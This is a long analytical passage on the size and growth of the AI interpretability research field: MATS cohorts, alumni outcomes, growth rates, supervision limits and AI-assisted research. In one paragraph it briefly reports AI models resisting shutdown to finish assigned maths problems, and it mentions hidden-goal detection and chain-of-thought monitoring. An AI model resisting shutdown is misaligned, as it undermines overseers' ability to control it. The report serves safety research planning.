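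The interpretability share appears to fall from 52% to 15% in a year and a half and then double in six months. MATS intended at least part of the fall. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". It worried that it might unintentionally steer the whole field, since it had about 60 fellows and estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers in total. In winter 2025, MATS reduced interpretability's share and took on more work on evaluations and on oversight and control, which means keeping AI systems in check even if they misbehave.

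The method of counting also changed. The 52% included any presentation that featured interpretability at all, whereas MATS (2025) listed each poster under a single track. At least four posters under other tracks in summer 2025 also involved activations or weights. One, listed under evaluations, used probes and steering to study a model's concept of itself. Counting these four as interpretability raises the share from 15% to 21%.

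Changes in how projects were classified may also explain some of the later rise. For winter 2026, MATS (2026) classified tests of chain-of-thought monitoring (monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) as interpretability. The previous summer, it had put several similar projects under evaluations or oversight.

The best available figure for summer 2026 comes from admissions. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the programme's 34 empirical streams, each led by one or more mentors, by subject. Mentors in the eight interpretability streams ranked 41 applicants they would take, or 22% of the 189 applicants ranked by any mentor. This excludes Neel Nanda's stream, which selects separately, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. However, some of the 41 may have joined a stream on another subject whose mentors also ranked them.

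Multiplying these shares by cohort sizes gives about 33 interpretability fellows in winter 2023–24, 15 in summer 2025 and 27 in winter 2026. The estimate for summer 2026 is about 23, or a little over 30 if Nanda's fellows are additional to that share. MATS has nearly doubled in size since early 2024, but the number of people it trains in interpretability per cohort has probably not grown, so its total intake is a poor measure of growth in interpretability.

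### Why cohort size doesn't measure interest

Applications to MATS rose fivefold between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, while the number of places less than doubled. The acceptance rate fell from 15% to 5.7%.

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mentors reviewed 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A language model had screened out 212 who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and MATS had cut another 1,187 based on scores produced with a language model's help. The mentors ranked 189 applicants, and MATS made offers to 126, of whom 108 accepted, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

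The rise in applications probably exaggerates the growth in interest. In 2023–24, most mentors set applicants demanding questions and tasks, which MATS knew would discourage some people from applying. In 2026, everyone started with a general application. Summer may also suit students better than winter.

Funding and mentors limit the number of places. MATS was short of funding in winter 2023–24 and cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 extra fellows, more than a quarter of the cohort. The number of people who wanted to come had not changed. For winter 2025, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS took about 80. For the following cohort, 115 people offered to mentor and 57 did, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

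Many people who want to train in interpretability can't get a place. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to the eight interpretability streams, and mentors ranked 7% of them. Many of the other 563 presumably also applied to streams on evaluations or control, so not all of them were committed to interpretability.

SPAR is easier to get into. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put the acceptance rate for one cohort at about 18%, but the rate alone doesn't give the cohort's size. The MATS figure is only a minimum for all training routes, because a total would also need the number of places at SPAR, Anthropic Fellows and ARENA, and the share of each that goes to interpretability.

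Adding up applications would be an even worse way to count people than adding up places, because one person can apply to several programs. For example, yeedrag applied to both SPAR and MATS but got into only SPAR, and would be counted twice in a total of applications.

### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda's stream is one of the longest-running at MATS and is devoted to interpretability. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, describes the steps for the winter 2026 intake:

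1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then send in a write-up.
2. About 32 of them join a paid five-week online phase. They prepare part-time for three weeks and then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint.
3. About eight go on to a 12-week phase in Berkeley, mainly on the strength of their sprint. Each pair writes a paper and has a 90-minute check-in with Nanda every week.
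4. Many stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper or write a second one.

The next intake also had about 32 places in the online phase, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mailing list for mathematicians. Mathematicians are a sensible audience, since MATS found that the mathematics score best predicted whether a mentor ranked an applicant to the other interpretability streams that summer. An applicant who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked, with the other scores held equal.

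About eight of the 32 reach the final phase, so counting all 32 would overstate the size of the stream fourfold. Some of the others stay in the field. In summer 2025, five of them found other mentors at MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints.

The result was similar in summer 2026, when 23 of Nanda's trainees were also in the regular MATS process. Mentors ranked 13 of them (57%), compared with 19% of all applicants who reached the same stage on the empirical track. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* notes that Nanda may have made some of these rankings himself. Even so, eight of the 13 had scored too low to pass the earlier stage normally.

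The interpretability share at MATS depends heavily on this one stream. Eight of the 16 fellows named on the 11 interpretability posters from summer 2025 worked with Nanda. Without them, the share of fellows on interpretability posters would have been 9% instead of 16%.

### What happens to alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (broadly, technical safety), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

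The 85 or so who didn't reply could change these figures a lot. If r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who work in safety, the true share for all alumni lies between

r × p and r × p + (1 − r).

The lower limit assumes that none of the people who didn't reply work in safety, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. The range is 23% to 77% for the 49% figure, and 36% to 90% when independent researchers are included. The true share is probably below the survey figure, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer. But some researchers with demanding jobs may not have answered either, which would make the survey figure too low.

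*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed on after the winter 2023–24 programme. Within five months of finishing, 61% of those who replied were working full-time on AI safety. The report's percentages fit 18 replies, so 61% is 11 people. The same formula gives a range of 31% to 81%. These fellows had passed a second round of selection, so their results should be better than a typical cohort's.

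A third survey, in 2025, received 123 replies, roughly a quarter of the more than 450 people MATS says it has trained. The results are hard to use. MATS's table shows 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to "80%+". The table also shows at least half of every cohort at leading AI companies, so many people must be counted in both columns unless there is an error. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper limit.

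The programme's headline figures are similar. MATS used to report that 80% of people who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. It now reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The newer figure adds people who finished in 2025, some of whom may still have been looking for jobs, so the drop may not mean that earlier alumni left the field.

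All of these percentages are for safety as a whole. On interpretability, the 2024 report says only that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who continued in research. Nanda reports having mentored 50 junior researchers by August 2025, seven of whom were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. The share doing interpretability research anywhere was therefore at least 14%, since this count leaves out anyone doing it at a university, start-up or government institute.

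MATS selects people who already look likely to succeed, so a high employment rate among its fellows doesn't show that the programme caused it. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done otherwise, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose alignment research with one, so up to 37% might have done this work anyway. This affects how much credit MATS deserves but doesn't change the number of researchers.

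### From a cohort to added researchers

The number of full-time interpretability researchers that a cohort eventually adds is

places × interpretability share × completion rate × share employed in safety × share of those in interpretability × share new to the field.

This table applies the formula to the 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
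| Places filled | 108 | 108 | 108 | MATS |
| Working on interpretability | 22% | 26% | 31% | Rankings for summer 2026 (low), posters from winter 2026 (high) |
| Complete the programme | 90% | 95% | 100% | Assumption |
| Later employed in safety | 49% | 61% | 75% | 2024 survey, extension survey, MATS website |
| Of those, employed in interpretability | 40% | 60% | 80% | Assumption |
| New to the field | 63% | 80% | 100% | Nanda's stream (low), otherwise assumption |
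| **Researchers added** | **3** | **8** | **20** | |

The 63% comes from summer 2025, when five of Nanda's eight fellows had little experience with mechanistic interpretability. In the low case, the other three count as already in the field. Some of them may have been students without full-time posts, who could still add to the number of people working full-time in the field.

In the middle case, 108 fellows yield eight additional researchers. The low and high results are unlikely, like the ends of Arb's summed ranges. The employment rates are also on the high side, since the 49% includes interns and the 61% comes from people who had won an extension. The weakest number is the share of employed alumni who stay in interpretability. If it were 30% instead of 60%, the middle result would be four.

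Some of these eight people will arrive after 2026, because a fellow who finishes in August 2026 and takes a 12-month extension won't look for a job until the second half of 2027. The cohort also does research during the programme. In the middle case, about 28 fellows work on interpretability for 12 weeks, or 6.5 FTE over the year (28 × 12/52). That contribution ends with the programme unless the fellows stay on or another cohort replaces them.

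### Alumni of two programmes

Many people attend more than one programme, so two programmes could fairly count the same person as a success. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus mentioned learning machine learning skills at ARENA, and another was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, a separate training programme.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a course has 30 graduates and a fellowship has 100, and that 10 people did both. The two programmes have trained 120 people, not 130. If the course reports that 15 of its graduates now work in interpretability and the fellowship reports 60, the sum is 75. But if eight people are included in both figures, only 67 people work in the field, and the sum is 12% too high.

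Double counting can also happen within a single programme. Of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, 36 continued into the extension that followed, so the two stages had 63 fellows in total, not 99. Nanda's online and final phases overlap in the same way. In its 2025 survey, MATS avoids this by assigning each person to the latest cohort they joined. To do the same across programmes, the organisers would have to compare lists of names.

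## Growth rates and what they imply for research capacity

Growth rates for interpretability and closely related groups range from about −10% to as much as 150% a year. Some measure growth in the number of people, and others in papers or places on a training programme. The first row of the table uses 5 to 10 people for Rob Wiblin's "handful" in 2020 and 200 for Neel Nanda's "couple of hundred" in 2025. The rate for conference papers is calculated from a 9.5-fold rise, using the four years between the midpoints of the two periods.

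| Evidence | What it counts | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's and Nanda's remarks | People in mechanistic interpretability | 2020–2025 | 82% to 109% | 1.2 to 0.9 |
| Arb's reviews | FTEs in the main mechanistic entry | 2023–2025 | 12% to 58% | 6.2 to 1.5 |
| Arb's reviews | The same, with sparse autoencoder work added for 2025 | 2023–2025 | 37% to 94% | 2.2 to about 1 |
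| List of organisations | FTEs at interpretability organisations | 2022–2025 | 56% to 93% | 1.6 to about 1 |
| List of organisations | FTEs in all technical AI safety | 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability team | 2023 | 50% to 150% | 1.7 to 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety team | Early 2023 to August 2024 | 47% | 1.8 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Submissions | May 2024 to May 2026 | 143% | 0.8 |
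| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | Different first authors | May 2024 to May 2026 | About 130% | 0.8 |
| Three main conferences | Interpretability papers classed as AI safety | 2020–22 to 2024–26 | At least 76% | At most 1.2 |
| MATS | Fellows in all subjects | 2024–2026 | 16% | 4.7 |
| MATS | Interpretability fellows in the winter cohort | 2024–2026 | About −10% | – |

### Which rates are comparable

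The two workshop rates, which are similar, are the easiest to compare, because they describe the same event on the same dates.

The list of organisations in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* can be used to compare the growth of interpretability with that of technical AI safety as a whole. The comparison is fair only if both growth rates cover the same years and use the same assumption about how big each organisation was in 2022.

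| Assumption about staff in 2022 | Interpretability, 2022–2025 | Technical AI safety, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation already had its present size | 29% | 16% |
| Organisations grew in a straight line from one FTE | 112% | 56% |
| Starting points taken mainly from McAleese's 2022 count, without independent researchers | 56% to 93% | 45% |

Interpretability grew faster under all three assumptions, and about twice as fast under the first two. But comparing its growth rates of 56% to 93% with the 21% for technical safety would be misleading, because the 21% figure covers 15 years and leaves out hiring by existing organisations.

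Conference papers haven't shown the same lead, at least since 2024. The list of organisations may exaggerate the lead, because six of its ten interpretability organisations began in 2024 and it counts all of Anthropic's safety staff as working on interpretability.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's growth rates each reflect a single company's hiring, over overlapping periods, but they are only loosely comparable because Google DeepMind's covers a much broader safety team. Arb's wider range and McAleese's range for interpretability overlap almost completely, but this only weakly supports either, since ranges that wide would probably overlap anyway.

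### A false growth rate

Anthropic estimated in April 2024 that there were 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. McAleese's table has 122 FTEs at interpretability organisations in 2025. These figures cover different groups, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Treating them as a single series would give a growth rate of 144% a year if they were 12 months apart, or 81% if they were 18 months apart.

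Anthropic's figure of 50 people covers every employer, while the figure of 122 leaves out Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 122 also includes 40 people at Anthropic, apparently its whole safety staff and not just the 17 on its interpretability team.

Suppose that nobody joined or left the field after April 2024, and that Anthropic already had 40 safety staff. Switching to McAleese's categories would add 23 people at Anthropic and raise the total from 50 to 73. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 12 interpretability researchers between them (an invented number), removing them would lower the total to 61. The field would seem to have grown by 22%, entirely because of the change in categories.

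University groups make the mismatch worse. The groups led by David Bau and Max Tegmark account for 17 of the 122, and many of their members are presumably students, whom Anthropic may not have counted as full-time. Calculating a usable growth rate would require either a second Anthropic estimate using the original definition or 2024 staff numbers from the organisations on McAleese's list.

### How many people are new

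Even a correct growth rate for people wouldn't show how fast research capacity is growing, because a field that grows quickly is full of beginners. Suppose it starts the year with N people, a fraction a of them leave, and the total grows by a fraction g. At the end of the year there are (1 + g)N people, of whom (1 − a)N were there at the start. The other (g + a)N are new, so the share of people in their first year is

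(g + a) / (1 + g).

This assumes that nobody joins and leaves within the same year. If the rates stay constant and newcomers are as likely to leave as anyone else, the share with at least three years in the field is ((1 − a) / (1 + g))³. The table assumes that 10% of people leave each year.

| Annual growth | In their first year | At least three years in the field | Newcomers per person with three years |
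|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 73% | 0.1 |
| 21% | 26% | 41% | 0.6 |
| 56% | 42% | 19% | 2.2 |
| 93% | 53% | 10% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 55% | 9% | 6.0 |

At 21% growth, about a quarter of the field is new, and people with three years' experience outnumber newcomers. At 100% growth, more than half of the field is new, and there are six newcomers for every person with three years' experience.

The 10% exit rate is a guess, since none of the counts includes data on who leaves. The rate matters more when growth is slow. Raising it to 20% increases the first-year share from 26% to 34% at 21% growth, but only from 55% to 60% at 100% growth. The formula also doesn't account for previous experience, and some newcomers, like the former neuroscientist Dan Mossing, already know how to do research.

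### Supervision

Beginners need someone to help them choose problems and notice mistakes. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, some of them MATS staff, is based on 31 anonymous interviews with research leaders, funders and others in AI safety. Most organisations wanted "iterators", people who can run many experiments quickly and learn from the results. The safety teams at large AI companies had long backlogs of experiments for them to run.

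Organisations approaching about 20 FTEs also strongly needed managers who understood the research well enough to coordinate it. According to yams and colleagues, too few such managers were arriving from other fields or moving up from technical jobs. A team that doubles from 5 to 10 people may need only more experimenters, but doubling again to 20 probably also requires a manager.

MATS did another 23 interviews at the end of 2025 and found that a lack of senior people was a major bottleneck. Each senior person can supervise only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and promising beginners struggle to get in. Some large organisations had enough supervisors to grow, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

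Both sets of interviews cover AI safety as a whole, and MATS describes its 2025 findings as impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS trains researchers and uses the same report to ask for donations, so it has an interest in showing that training is scarce. Still, the finding is consistent with the field's fast growth.

In the final phase of Nanda's MATS stream, about eight fellows work in pairs, and meetings alone take up about six hours of Nanda's week. A field that doubles every year has six newcomers per experienced person, fewer than Nanda's eight, so a dedicated mentor can manage that ratio over 12 weeks. But if only half of the experienced people supervise anyone, each of them would need to take 12 newcomers.

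### Access to models and computing power

Computing power is probably less of a limit in interpretability than in most AI research. Nanda told Wiblin that researchers don't need to train language models, and that once someone has used a lot of computing power to train a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, others can use it many times with little. Making sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, however, took Nanda's team 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

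Research capacity also depends on access to models. Outsiders can study the internals of models whose developers publish the weights, but not those of most leading commercial models. Additional university researchers therefore mainly add to work on open models. Their findings may also apply to commercial models, but someone with access has to check.

Even inside the companies, new staff may take time to become useful. According to yams and colleagues, almost every safety job at the largest AI companies requires very strong software skills, because many developers would struggle with the companies' large codebases. MATS's interviewees also said that people can learn to put safety methods into production systems only at these companies. The companies often fill those jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems.

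### Duplicated effort

Researchers in a larger field are more likely to duplicate each other's work. For example, Anthropic and other groups discovered at the same time that sparse autoencoders could separate a model's concepts, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei.

Economists often represent duplication by assuming that research output varies as

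L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers and λ is below 1. The economist Charles Jones used this form in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.5, or 1.41, so 100% more people produce 41% more research. If λ is 0.75, they produce 68% more. The true value for interpretability is unknown, and probably depends on how quickly groups share unfinished work.

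Some repetition is useful. Nanda told Wiblin that one of his papers needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors, and that he still wasn't entirely sure the third was right. When so many results need correcting, a second team working on the same question may be worth funding.

A shortage of computing power can also produce this kind of curve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to the discovery of better algorithms. If computing power stays fixed, output varies as the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour. Cotra was writing about research that makes AI more capable. Interpretability experiments usually need less computing power, so a shortage should limit the gains from extra labour less.

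### Too few people or too many

In a 2025 essay, Amodei calls for many more people to work on interpretability. He describes a race between understanding AI models and making them more powerful. He bet that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and encourages academics, independent researchers and neuroscientists to work on it.

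Amodei's company benefits if more people train in interpretability, since it hires them and invests in interpretability start-ups. The essay also doesn't estimate how much time extra researchers would save. If output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, doubling the field would shorten a ten-year task to about seven years, and quadrupling it would shorten the task to five. Under those assumptions, more hiring would help but wouldn't by itself close the gap that worries Amodei.

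In 2023, Gavin wrote in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, with low confidence, that interpretability "probably has its share" of people. Gavin also acknowledged that it is an excellent way into safety research, with plenty of projects ready for beginners. That may be part of the reason it attracts so many people.

Some critics argue that newcomers choose interpretability for the career skills. Interpretability projects teach machine learning engineering, which well-paid employers outside safety also want, so they are less risky for a beginner than more theoretical work. Interpretability researchers could then be plentiful even if other safety work needed them more. This seems plausible, but interpretability may instead attract people who already like engineering. Finding out how many trainees later leave for ordinary engineering jobs would help, though it wouldn't show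 why they chose the field.

In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda expected interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety subjects, because its problems are unusually attractive and its teaching materials are better. Nanda's view is that someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected subject. But Nanda also thinks that a much larger share of AI researchers should work on safety, including interpretability, and that researchers can't switch subjects as easily as people assume in this kind of planning.

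Nanda no longer expects researchers to fully reverse engineer a large model, but thinks even a 90% understanding would help people test models, monitor them and investigate incidents. This weakens one argument for a smaller field, that the work is pointless unless it succeeds completely.

Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Amodei compares interpretability with the speed of AI progress, whereas Gavin considered how safety researchers are divided between subjects. Interpretability can have too few people for the size of the problem and still have more than its share of a very small safety workforce.

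In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese compared AI safety with other large technical projects, including the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (about 2,000). McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major problem. The figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search, and the size of a genome project is weak evidence of how many people are needed to understand a neural network. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

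### What would change people's minds

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between supporters and sceptics, sets out what evidence each side would find convincing. The sceptics wanted researchers to do something useful with the methods and compare the results with those of other approaches. They also wanted better measurements of how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for.

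One participant thought that explanations of large models would need to account for about 99% of performance. They roughly calculated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could leave out whatever made GPT-4 more capable, and perhaps more dangerous. The best example a supporter of the field offered was an explanation of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, a much weaker model. It accounted for 77% of that head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

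The supporter disagreed that 99% was necessary, because the important differences between two models might lie in a few crucial places, but would have been notably less optimistic if shown convincing evidence that it was. A participant also suggested an experiment that could persuade the sceptics. Researchers would add an explanation from a large model to a small one and test whether this closes 80% of the performance gap on a task where the large model is far better.

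Results since then support both sides. Nanda told Wiblin that teams using sparse autoencoders won a competition to find a model's hidden goal. But in tests by Nanda's team, simple probes detected harmful prompts better than more sophisticated methods. And when AI models resisted being shut down, a colleague read their written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the maths problems they had been given. They stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more.

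In 2026, Barez and colleagues were still unsure whether current mechanistic methods suit the serious failures that other safety methods handle badly. More successes against such failures would strengthen the case for more interpretability researchers, especially if simpler methods did worse on the same budget.

None of these tests directly measures the value of one more researcher. The case for hiring is stronger if supervisors have good projects and time to supervise, but nobody to do the work. It is weaker if newcomers mostly repeat existing results, or if similar people achieve more in other safety subjects. The 604 applications to MATS's interpretability streams in summer 2026 show that many people want to do this research, but not how much the field would gain if they joined.

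### How AI assistance breaks the link between people and output

Headcounts become a poorer guide to research capacity as AI does more of the work. The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research is about AI development in general. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

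METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

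Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The assessment also measures how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how fast its interpretability team makes discoveries, so it can't provide a multiplier for interpretability headcounts.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

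1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be doing so about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In the square-root model, labour must therefore speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

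Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain, although it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally. Cotra thinks a tenfold speed-up is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

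A headcount could badly understate how much AI tools increase research capacity. If such tools doubled the output of a 20-person interpretability team in a year, a headcount would show no growth. Under the duplication formula with λ at 0.5, the team would have needed to grow to 80 people to double its output by hiring.

Nanda suggested to Wiblin in July 2025 that AI might already be speeding up interpretability more than it was speeding up the development of leading models. Coding assistants were better at writing new prototypes than at working in huge old codebases, and interpretability involves more prototyping. The latest group of MATS fellows was also noticeably more productive than earlier ones. Nanda guessed that AI was the reason, but allowed that the fellows might simply be very good. Work that needs little computing power should also benefit more as computing power becomes the main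 limit on AI research.

Some interpretability work already depends on AI labour. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and used AI to help identify what such features mean. A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million features would need 500,000 hours, or about 240 years of full-time work.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

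Labelling features is a narrow task, and several studies from 2026 test whether AI agents can do more of a researcher's job. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the best match for each among 131,072 features in a Google model. The agents wrote their own test sentences, saw which features responded, revised their guesses, and submitted one feature for each concept.

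Tan and colleagues compared these with features that experts had chosen. They scored each feature on how strongly it responded relative to all the others, whether it could distinguish the concept from similar text (for example, English text about Portuguese), and whether amplifying it made the model produce the concept.

| Test | Best agent's score | Score of experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | 75.35 | 100.00 |
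| Telling the concept from similar text | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Changing the model's output | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| **Overall** | **65.82** | **85.56** |

The best score in each row is the highest that any of the ten agent set-ups achieved on that test. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that accompanied the concept, but only about half as good at finding one that changed the model's output. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misinterpreted their own measurements, which is a serious weakness because interpretability researchers rely on interventions to separate causes from coincidences.

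The benchmark doesn't measure how much time an agent saves a human researcher, since no people did the tasks under the same conditions. It also covers only one well-defined step, with ready-made tools and a known goal. Its September 2026 results are weak evidence about newer models.

Comparing an agent's findings with published research can be misleading, though it might seem a more realistic test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designed and ran its own experiments to explain the components of circuits that people had already studied. Its explanations seemed competitive with the published ones, but an agent could, for instance, have seen the published answer during training, and a human explanation may itself be incomplete. The paper proposes a different test, which checks whether components that an agent groups together have similar functions.

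AI could also take over some of the checking that senior people now do. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews interpretability research by examining the code and data as well as the paper. Running the code makes this a more demanding check than judging the text alone. The agent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 issues that human reviewers had missed. But the study didn't test whether the agent could decide which projects to start, which is harder than finding faults in finished ones.

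The parts of the job that AI can't do well limit the total gain. Suppose writing code and running experiments takes up 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes this ten times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. A project then takes 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of its original time, so the researcher finishes about 2.2 times as many projects in the same period. Even if the coding and experiments took no time, the gain would be only 2.5 times. Misread measurements would reduce the gain further, because somebody has to find the errors.

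Beginners may gain less from AI tools than senior people. MATS's interviewees said experienced engineers used the tools far more effectively because they recognised and corrected badly designed code, whereas juniors often accepted it. Nanda had told Wiblin a few months earlier that AI helped newcomers more than experts, mainly because it was so good at explaining things. The two views are compatible if AI helps beginners learn the subject faster but doesn't yet give them the judgement to check its work.

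Organisations in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose research directions and manage AI systems. If they are right, the number of interpretability jobs could stop growing while output continues to rise. With fewer junior jobs, fewer people would gain the experience to supervise others, which could worsen the shortage of senior researchers.
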